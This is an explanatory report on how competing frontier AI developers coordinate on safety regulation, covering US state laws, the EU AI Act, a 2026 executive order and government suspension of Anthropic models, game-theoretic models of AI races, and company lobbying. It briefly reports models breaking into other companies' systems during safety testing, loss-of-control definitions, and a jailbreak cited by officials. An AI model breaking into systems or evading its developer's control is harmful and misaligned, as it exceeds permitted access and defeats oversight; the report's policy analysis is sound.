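# How rival AI developers coordinate on safety and regulation, and why it is hard

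## The companies, the rules they share and the ways they can act together

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. In late 2026 the leading American ones are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI (the Grok chatbot). They compete for the same customers, engineers, chips and investors, which gives them plenty of reason to distrust one another. But they also face much the same laws, and an accident at one can lead to new rules or a public backlash that affects all six, so they have some reason to act together on safety and regulation.

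The six companies earn their money in different ways. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell access to their models, through subscriptions and pay-per-use fees for businesses, though OpenAI has also begun to sell advertising in ChatGPT. Google and Meta earn their money mainly from advertising. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing, trains its own models and resells OpenAI's. Google and Microsoft own large clouds, while Anthropic rents computing power. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's computing deals with Amazon's cloud arm, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so Google is both a supplier to Anthropic and a competitor.

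The companies also differ in how they release their models. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers use it over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can run and alter it. Meta's Llama family is the best-known American example. OpenAI, Google and xAI have published the weights of some smaller or older models, while Anthropic keeps Claude closed.

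Because of these differences, the same rule burdens some companies more than others. A month's delay to a new model hurts a company that sells little else more than it hurts one that sells advertising. A developer can switch off a dangerous closed model in an afternoon, but nobody can recall weights once they are published.

### The rules on paper

A company's regulatory exposure is the costs, duties and penalties that a law or an official's decision can impose on it. In the United States, the part set by written law comes mostly from the states, and the model was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The act covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning. A covered developer counts as "large" and has heavier duties if it and its affiliates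 had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. In it, the company explains how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it handles the risks of using the model internally. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The company publishes a summary of its risk assessments, and of outsiders' part in them, with each new frontier model. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services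 a summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine the company for breaking it. The law itself sets no safety standard. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims, so that lawmakers can gather evidence for later rules.

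California's duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers must report theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, only if death or injury results. In August 2026 Meta became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing, Nolan reported. A developer would probably not have to report such a break-in to California if nobody was hurt.

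New York copied most of this, often word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same computing threshold, revenue test and definition of catastrophe. It also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, and each large developer must file a statement of its ownership and contacts with that office before operating a frontier model in the state. The large developers share the cost of the office. An earlier version of the act was much harsher. Morrison Foerster noted in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the 2026 amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their previous level and replaced a test based on computing power with California's revenue test.

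Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law is similar to the other two, but it is the only one that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied and explain each deviation, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report.

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue test, so it also covers smaller developers. It applies to every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. All of them must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation and inform the firms that build on the model, unless the model is open-weight and poses no systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than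 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that the European disclosures go directly to regulators, whereas California's SB 53 makes its transparency reports public.

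The main instrument in Washington is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It covers models based on their hacking ability rather than on size or money. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, uses a classified set of tests to decide whether that ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

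In early August the largest companies agreed to a framework for carrying this out, but the administration declined to publish it. Nolan reported that it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and present national-security risks. He also reported, citing a person familiar with the briefing, that officials had not clearly defined either term. A company would reportedly submit a model that was nearly ready to launch, and its own employees would have only limited access during the review.

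The deadlines, penalties and dates differ more than the definitions do.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergency | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
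| Illinois | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergency | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| US executive order | None | None | June 2026 |

Federal law could override all three American state laws at once, which is called preemption. SB 53 contains a clause that yields to federal law. Two federal drafts in 2026 would have preempted state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) covered a House draft from June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft from September combined preemption with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal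 power to stop releases.

### How far the exposure is identical

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard". The companies' exposure is roughly the same under the American definitions but differs in most other respects.

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company that has just crossed the $500 million threshold. For a company with revenue of $100 billion it is 0.001%, which is negligible unless violations accumulate. The European fine scales with turnover, so at 3% the larger company would owe $3 billion. That turnover includes business unrelated to AI, so a developer that earns most of its money from advertising or office software risks a larger European fine than its AI business alone would suggest.

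The frameworks also make companies' legal exposure differ. Each company writes its own, and California and New York can fine it for breaking its promises, so a company that makes detailed and demanding promises has more to be fined for than one that stays vague. New York's law requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each risk. California's lacks those two words, so New York's may leave slightly less room for vagueness. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail, and which companies the law should cover, among the choices California faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

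Nolan found that the August framework appears to leave out open-weight models, though only a small group of people can confirm this while the text stays private. Some observers thought the exclusion would help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would move to closed models that had something like a government seal of approval.

All these differences are small compared with what an official can do to a single company. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred every foreign national from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States, and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos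 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

The fullest public account of the reasons is Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), though Anthropic is an interested party. It says the letter gave no specifics. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It objected to a blocking power without a transparent process in statute, not to such a power in itself. The government allowed a partial return of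 Mythos 5 and lifted the controls a few days later, on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

While those models were still offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI announced a "limited preview" at the government's request, but DW reported that the company did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* put the number of organisations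 with access at around 20. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July.

A White House official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that no permission for releases "is required or granted" and that the decisions rest with the companies. The text of the June order supports this, and Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licence without a statute. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post on the site of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the result a de facto approval regime, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress agreed in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

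The critics have the stronger argument. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department took a competitor's best products off the market. The department used powers that do not depend on the June order, and any company in OpenAI's position would weigh the risk of being next. Because officials can act against one developer at a time, each developer has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington on its own. Action against one developer also sends some of its customers to rivals, whose models stay on sale.

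### The forms of joint action

Companies in this position can still work together in ways familiar from other industries. Joint lobbying means asking legislators and officials to adopt or reject the same law, though the six have asked for different things. A pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise that no law enforces directly. In information sharing, one company warns the others of a threat it has found, such as a software flaw or a new jailbreak. The June order also told agencies to form a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. An industry can also fund or run a standards body, or self-regulatory organisation, which sets rules for its members and may discipline them, with or without government supervision.

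The most ambitious form of coordination is a joint slowdown, usually through conditional commitments in which each developer promises to slow its work only if named others verifiably do the same. On 3 September 2026, the legislators behind the three state laws asked for such a slowdown. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The legislators turned to the companies because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not offer the framework as a substitute for legislation.

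## Why companies under the same rules struggle to act together

A pacing framework of the kind the three legislators proposed would require each company to give something up for a benefit that all of them share. Companies often fail to do this even when all of them would gain, because each has a reason to leave the sacrifice to others. Economists call this a collective-action problem. An AI developer that declines to help pay for a lobbying campaign saves some money and leaves the others to cover the rest, but one that declines to hold back a risky model can also take its rivals' customers while they wait. Restraint is therefore the harder problem, and it needs different remedies.

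### Lobbying as a public good

A better law applies even to companies that did nothing to win it. This makes it a public good for the industry, meaning a benefit that no member can keep from the others. The standard analysis is the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to further it, contrary to what many social scientists then assumed. In a large group, Olson argued, self-interested members will not contribute to something they all want unless they are forced to or offered a separate reward. In a small group, one member may provide it alone, but only if its own gain exceeds the whole cost.

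Suppose five AI companies would each gain $100 million from a better law, and any one of them could run an $8 million campaign that raises the chance of passing it by five percentage points. The campaign is worth 5% of $100 million, or $5 million, to the company that pays for it, so that company would lose $3 million. The five companies together would gain $25 million, about three times the cost. Because each company would lose money by paying alone, none of them runs the campaign.

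If one company's stake doubles to $200 million, its return rises to $10 million, so it gains $2 million after paying $8 million for the campaign. The other four gain $5 million each without spending anything, which is known as free riding. Olson called this a tendency towards the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones. The campaign will also be smaller than the group would like. If spending a second $8 million would add another three points, it would be worth $18 million to the five companies together but only $6 million to the large one, so the large one stops after the first $8 million.

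The companies could split the cost, and with equal stakes two of them would be enough, each paying $4 million for a return of $5 million. But a split among all five is unstable. Each would pay $1.6 million, and any one of them could drop out knowing that the campaign would still be worth funding for the other four. The same would be true for the second and third companies to leave. The last two would have to stay, because the campaign would end if either left. Every company would rather be one of the three that leave, so they may never agree on who pays.

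Olson called a group like this "intermediate". It is small enough for members to notice who is not contributing, but no member gains enough to pay for everything. He thought such a group might or might not act together. A "privileged" group has at least one member that would pay for everything alone, like the company with $200 million at stake.

Large groups do worse. If the same $500 million gain were spread over 100 companies, the campaign would be worth $250,000 to each, so 32 of them would have to contribute to break even. Finding and persuading 32 companies also costs money, and few would notice if one more stayed away. Olson's evidence from American trade associations fits this fairly well. Most were small, and he cited the political scientist V. O. Key's finding that in almost half of them a handful of members bore nearly 50% of the cost. Many also attracted members with members-only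 services, such as trade statistics and credit references.

Frontier developers are few and have a great deal at stake, so on Olson's account they should manage to lobby for a law they all want. One of them may well gain enough from the law to pay for the whole campaign. But each company also wants clauses that suit only itself. Olson called a firm with its own political interest a "group of one" and had little doubt that it would act, since it doesn't have to wait for others and nobody can ride free on its spending. Companies are therefore likely to spend less on joint lobbying than its value to the industry would justify, but about as much on lobbying for private advantage as it is worth to them.

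### Costly restraint

Olson also explained why some joint efforts can tolerate free riders and others cannot. A lobbying group welcomes new members, because one more beneficiary takes nothing away from the rest, and it can usually manage without any particular company. A cartel that restricts output to keep prices high needs almost every firm to join, because a single firm outside the agreement can expand its sales until it has taken the whole benefit. A firm that knows this can demand generous terms for joining. An agreement to hold back AI models resembles a cartel in this respect, even when its purpose is safety, because customers can go to any company that has not held back.

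In a simple game that illustrates the problem, two AI companies each decide whether to test a new model thoroughly before releasing it. Testing takes time, and a company that tests alone loses the market to its rival. The table shows one company's payoffs, which are the same for the other.

| | Rival tests | Rival does not test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company tests | 3 | 0 |
| Company does not test | 4 | 1 |

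If the rival tests, the company gets 4 by skipping the tests and 3 by doing them. If the rival skips them, the company gets 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. Skipping is better in both cases, so it is the company's dominant strategy. The rival reasons the same way. Both therefore skip the tests and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested, a situation known as the prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to test does not help, because each company would still gain by breaking the promise, whatever it expected the other to do.

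A fine of more than 1 on any company that skips the tests reverses the result. With a fine of 1.5, skipping brings 2.5 when the rival tests and a loss of 0.5 when it does not, and testing is better both times. Both companies test, both earn 3 instead of 1, and nobody pays the fine. A company that cares only about profit can therefore have good reason to ask for a rule that binds it too. (It may also want a rule because it costs rivals more, which is a different motive.)

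The fine has to be large enough, though, and companies have to expect to pay it. If the authorities catch only half of the companies that skip the tests, the fine must be above 2. The American state laws probably fall well short of this. If releasing a model a month early brings in $50 million, California's maximum fine of $1 million does very little to deter it, and a company can avoid even that fine by leaving the test out of its framework.

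If an accident with an untested model would hurt everyone, including the company that released it, skipping tests while the rival tests becomes less attractive. The 4 in the table then drops to 2, and the other numbers stay the same. Testing is now better if the rival tests, by 3 to 2, but skipping is still better if the rival skips, by 1 to 0. The better choice therefore depends on what the company expects its rival to do. If it thinks the rival will test with probability p, testing is worth 3p on average and skipping is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Testing is better when p is above one half.

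Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both companies test and one in which neither does, and both companies much prefer the first. Neither wants to skip testing if its rival tests, but either may skip it for fear that the rival will. Evidence about what the rival is doing can therefore be enough to get both to test. Even a weak punishment also helps. A fine of 0.5 would not change what companies do in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the assurance game a company would then test if it thought its rival more than one-quarter likely to do so, rather than more than one-half.

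Much of the disagreement about whether AI companies can restrain themselves comes down to which of these two games they are playing.

### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave the best-known account of how competition could make AI companies neglect safety. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation, so the account came partly from within the industry. They assumed that companies care only about profit, which they did not believe but considered a useful worst case, and that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Under these assumptions, a company can get ahead by spending less on safety, which gives the rivals that fall behind a reason to cut their own safety spending. They call this cycle of cuts a race to the bottom.

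They asked why drug companies, which also want to reach the market quickly, do not have the same problem. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, liability law and customers make those companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. They expected this pressure to be weaker in AI because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on third parties, and a catastrophe could cause more damage than any company could pay for.

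The paper's definition of a collective-action problem covers both games, since it requires only that each company believes it does better by defecting, given what it expects the others to do. The paper lists five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each matches one number in the assurance game. A company needs 50% trust to begin with, and the last column shows how much it would need if that number alone moved half a point in the direction that favors cooperation.

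| Factor | What it changes | Trust then needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | The probability that the rival tests | 50%, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | Raises the 3 for testing together | 40% |
| Low exposure | Raises the 0 for testing alone | 33% |
| Low advantage | Lowers the 2 for skipping alone | 40% |
| Shared downside | Lowers the 1 when neither tests | 33% |

With these numbers, protecting a company that tests alone helps more than increasing the reward for testing together by the same amount. A government could protect such a company by, for example, preferring tested models when it buys software.

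Askell and colleagues suggested that companies correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open more of their development to oversight, and reward adherence to safety standards. They also stressed that companies can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. They acknowledged that cooperation between competitors is not always good for the public. A price war, for example, is a collective-action problem for the companies in it but benefits their customers.

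The weakest part of the argument is probably the claim that going first is an advantage. Askell and colleagues conceded that late entrants often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and wait until the market and the regulations are clearer. If that is true of AI, companies have less reason to hurry, which makes the problem smaller. But if progress comes in sudden leaps, the problem is larger, because one lead could be decisive and a company would have little reason to protect a relationship with rivals it expects to leave behind.

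### Formal models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first well-known mathematical model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

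Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and one team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by ε. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is larger than en.

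When μ and the enmity e both equal 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because winning then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that risk rises when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. At the same settings, it reaches 67% for two teams and 83% for five. When every team can see the others, the leader takes more risks the closer its nearest rival is. Knowing more about a rival helps in the assurance game but not in this model, because the teams choose once and can never respond to one another. A team that knows a rival is close hurries, and it has no later opportunity to reward the rival's caution or punish its haste.

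Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, dropped that restriction. In their model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to maximum speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. A disaster is possible only if the more capable company exceeds the level that safety research can handle, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. Each company earns more as its own models improve and less as its rival's do. Fudenberg and Koh compared racing, in which both companies always go at full speed, with "pacing", in which companies that are level advance only as fast as safety research does, and a company that is ahead may stop to let its rival catch up.

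The outcome depends on the hazard, which is roughly the rate at which racing would lead to disaster. Here α is how strongly a company's own progress raises its profit, β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers that profit, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum development speed.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race and permanent pacing cannot last.
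- If it is between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, between the two. Two companies that are level each get a value of 0.40 if they pace together and 0.345 if they race. But a company with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start. This is the assurance game again, except that the companies can watch each other and react.

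In Fudenberg and Koh's low-hazard case, which is easily mistaken for a prisoner's dilemma, both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they have no problem to solve. The public might still have one, because the model counts only the companies' profits, not everyone else's losses. Fudenberg and Koh also found that, under some further conditions, companies can sustain pacing exactly when both prefer it to racing. The threat that any cheating will set off a permanent race is enough to keep them pacing.

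Whether that threat works can depend on how quickly rivals detect cheating. In a further version, a company sees its rival's new models only when the rival deploys them, after a delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a cheater can build in secret. When the hazard is moderate, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, while when it is high, pacing can survive any delay. Verification among real developers would therefore need to cover unreleased models, since a company could keep to an agreed release schedule while pulling ahead internally.

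*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that players race however large the catastrophe might be. The catastrophe hits everyone, so it cancels out when a player compares its options. In the testing game, for example, suppose that a rival's untested model will cause an accident that takes 100 off each company's payoff, whatever the other company does. A company then loses 100 whether it tests or not, so skipping the tests is still better by 1, and would be even if the loss were larger.

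In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most capable AI model in existence, so a company that is ahead can lower it by stopping, and the disaster does not cancel out. The two results therefore differ mainly over whether one company's restraint changes the chance of disaster. It clearly would if that company were far ahead. If several developers were close together, one company's restraint would change that chance much less, and the bleaker model would probably be more accurate, unless the others responded by slowing down too.

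In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the payoffs assumed for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of what people can do. They accept that racing is the dominant strategy under the usual assumptions, but think those assumptions overstate the prize and understate the risks. They also think racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the testing game, this would mean that the payoff of 4 is not really available. They may be right about the public interest and even about the companies' own long-run interest, but a company acts on the payoffs it believes it faces.

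*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the push to race into impatience, the share of the danger that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. An agreement between companies could end the contest and make each company take account of the danger it poses to the others, but it would leave them as impatient as before.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, much as these models predict. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, too, the company that is behind always goes at full speed. An agreement is therefore most likely to fail with the companies that are behind, unless it leaves them room to catch up. In the experiment, however, players who took risks endangered only their own winnings, so it tested the temptation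 to hurry without the shared danger.

### Shared reputation

The assurance game depends on one company's accident hurting the others. Even an accident smaller than the disasters in the formal models could do this, because customers, insurers and regulators often cannot tell a careful company from a careless one and may punish the whole industry for what one member did. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the founding chairman of the American nuclear operators' safety institute described each licensed operator as "a hostage of each other licensee".

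Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured the effect in the American chemical industry. They studied 735 firms with chemical operations and 92 industrial accidents that injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000. For each accident, they compared the other firms' share prices over the next five days with the prices they would have expected without it. They excluded accidents that coincided with other major news about the company, such as a change of leadership. They also excluded the worst accident, the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Instead, they tested whether ordinary accidents did more damage to rivals after Bhopal than before it.

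Before Bhopal, an average accident at one chemical firm lowered the share price of another firm in the same line of business by about 0.3%. In the five years after Bhopal, the fall was about 1.1%. The effect became negligible once the industry's joint safety programme began. Over the whole period, the firm that had the accident lost about 1.4% if the number of injuries was average, and a further 2.6% if an employee died. In the late 1980s, then, an accident at a competitor may have lowered a chemical firm's share price nearly as much, in percentage terms, as an ordinary accident of its own.

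These are estimates of small movements in noisy data, and the models explain only 1% to 2% of the variation in returns. The main pattern still held when Barnett and King controlled for differences between firms and the time since Bhopal. They were careful not to claim that losses of this size led the industry to regulate itself.

The same thing happens in some other industries. Barnett and King cite earlier research on car recalls, which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company issuing the recall. The net effect could be different in AI, because an accident at one developer can hurt the others by bringing new rules but can also send them customers, as the June order against Anthropic could. The chemical estimates give only the net effect for one industry.

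A shared reputation also does less to make a company careful than it may seem to. A firm that has an accident pays for its own losses but not its rivals', so it still has too little reason to prevent one. The rivals do have a motive to make it behave better, but watching and disciplining a careless company costs money and benefits everyone, so each rival may leave the work to the others, as with lobbying.

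Groups do sometimes manage to act together. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and aquifers whose users had avoided ruining them without being forced to by a government. Barnett and King summarize her work as showing that this was possible where users could negotiate common rules, observe whether others followed them and enforce them. AI developers can negotiate within the limits of competition law, but they are much less able to observe one another because so much of their work happens inside the company.

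### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players, but the United States alone has at least six frontier developers. Extra players make the assurance game much harder. Suppose each company decides independently, and one company skipping the tests spoils the result for those that do them. With one rival, a company needs to be more than 50% confident that the rival will test. With five rivals, it needs to be more than 50% confident that all five will, which means about 87% confidence in each.

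In Armstrong and colleagues' model, which allows any number of teams, the risk also usually rises as teams join. *The AGI race and existential risk*, a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, reaches a similar conclusion. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the 2026 paper shows that splitting an industry's resources among more companies shifts the industry towards speed.

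Experiments with larger groups are only starting. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extended an idealised race from two companies to more than two, but the players were language models, which chose more extreme policies than people do. Its results are therefore weak evidence about how company boards would behave.

Foreign rivals weaken the case for a fine, because a national law may not reach them. If the fine in the earlier prisoner's dilemma applies to only one of the two companies, that company tests and its foreign rival does not. The company that tests ends up with 0, when it would have had 1 with no rule. A company can therefore support a rule that binds everyone and consistently oppose the same rule when it binds only companies at home. The EU's AI Act partly avoids this problem because it also binds foreign providers, but it does not reach a developer that can do without European customers.

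Governments may also have different goals from companies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that a government cares more about being ahead of its opponent than about safety as such. A country that pauses alone becomes less secure immediately, while the danger from badly controlled AI lies in the future. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model with a frontrunner and a laggard to argue that self-interest could instead lead both countries to a moratorium. That result depends heavily on how much better it is to win than to lose, because a country has little reason to accept extra risk to win if the loser of a safe race still does fairly well.

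The number of possible entrants is large. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Few of those programmes could have afforded to train a frontier model, so the count overstates how many parties an agreement would need today.

The most serious omission in Fudenberg and Koh's model is disagreement about how dangerous it is to race. The model assumes that both companies know the danger. Suppose instead that one company takes accidents seriously and sees an assurance game, with a payoff of 2 for being the only one to skip the tests. Its rival thinks accidents are unlikely and sees a prisoner's dilemma, where the same payoff is 4. The rival will not test whatever the other company does. The worried company knows this, so it does not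 test either. Better verification would only confirm that the rival is not testing. A fine above 1 would still get both companies to test, and each would consider itself better off. But a company that thinks the risk is close to zero sees testing only as a delay. It expects to earn more when nobody tests than when everybody does, so it has good reason to lobby against the fine.

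## Lobbying on AI law: where the companies agree and where they oppose one another

In 2026 the largest AI developers published what they want from lawmakers. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy documents of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All five accept that the government should see the most powerful models before the public does. They disagree about whether anyone should be able to stop a release, who should read the audits and what should happen to state laws. The comparison leaves out xAI, and its entry for Microsoft relies mainly on a document from 2023.

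### From SB 1047 to the proposals of 2026

The companies were already divided in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed strict security requirements and legal liability on frontier developers. OpenAI opposed it in a letter to the legislature, arguing that it would hamper the industry's growth and global leadership. Anthropic eventually backed it, without much enthusiasm. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote two public letters about the bill. He recalled in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, that he had mixed feelings because early rules can easily miss the real dangers, as Anthropic had found with its own voluntary safety policy. He thought a rigid list of requirements for future models would very likely put 95% of the compliance work into items that turned out to matter little. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

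The state laws that followed required much less, mainly that companies disclose how they manage risk. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 while it was still a bill, though it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. Amodei says the company also supported New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. OpenAI now says it supported all three, and Google says it has supported state laws that require safety frameworks. These after-the-fact statements come from companies with a stake in the matter, and they don't show how hard each one lobbied.

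Companies could also support these laws without changing much. Google notes that most frontier developers already have the kind of framework the laws require. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had gained little support, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

OpenAI built a strategy on the modest state laws. Chris Lehane, who runs its global affairs, called it "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). He wants large states to pass matching laws until these amount to a national standard that Congress can adopt. Each law would require a safety framework, incident reports and independent audits. He warned states against adding much else, because that would create a patchwork of different rules.

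By June 2026 the companies were proposing their own federal rules. OpenAI published a blueprint at the start of the month, Anthropic followed eight days later with a much stricter plan, and Google published a third on 25 June. The Axios article *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

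On 17 June, about a dozen technology executives had lunch with the leaders of the G7 countries in Évian-les-Bains, France. Five days earlier, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's two best models offline. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked for an American-led coalition to shape international rules. Amodei wanted it to cover access to frontier models and a chip trade that excluded China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an international forum to set testing standards. Canada's prime minister agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, but nobody made a binding commitment.

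Hassabis published his own proposal on 14 July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared it with those of Altman and Amodei and found that all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. All three also wanted the United States to set the terms, instead of a patchwork of states or rival countries. But they had different institutions in mind:

- Amodei took the Federal Aviation Administration as his model, a government agency that can ground an aircraft.
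- Hassabis preferred something like FINRA, the body through which American brokerages regulate themselves under federal supervision. It would start with voluntary reviews.
- Altman pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries and companies would have to meet its standards to get access to frontier models.

Rivals were unusually positive about Hassabis's plan. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reported that Altman called it "thoughtful", Elon Musk "a good starting point" and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark "excellent". This praise is weak evidence of agreement, because a company can praise a rival's plan and still lobby for its own. Clark also wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems.

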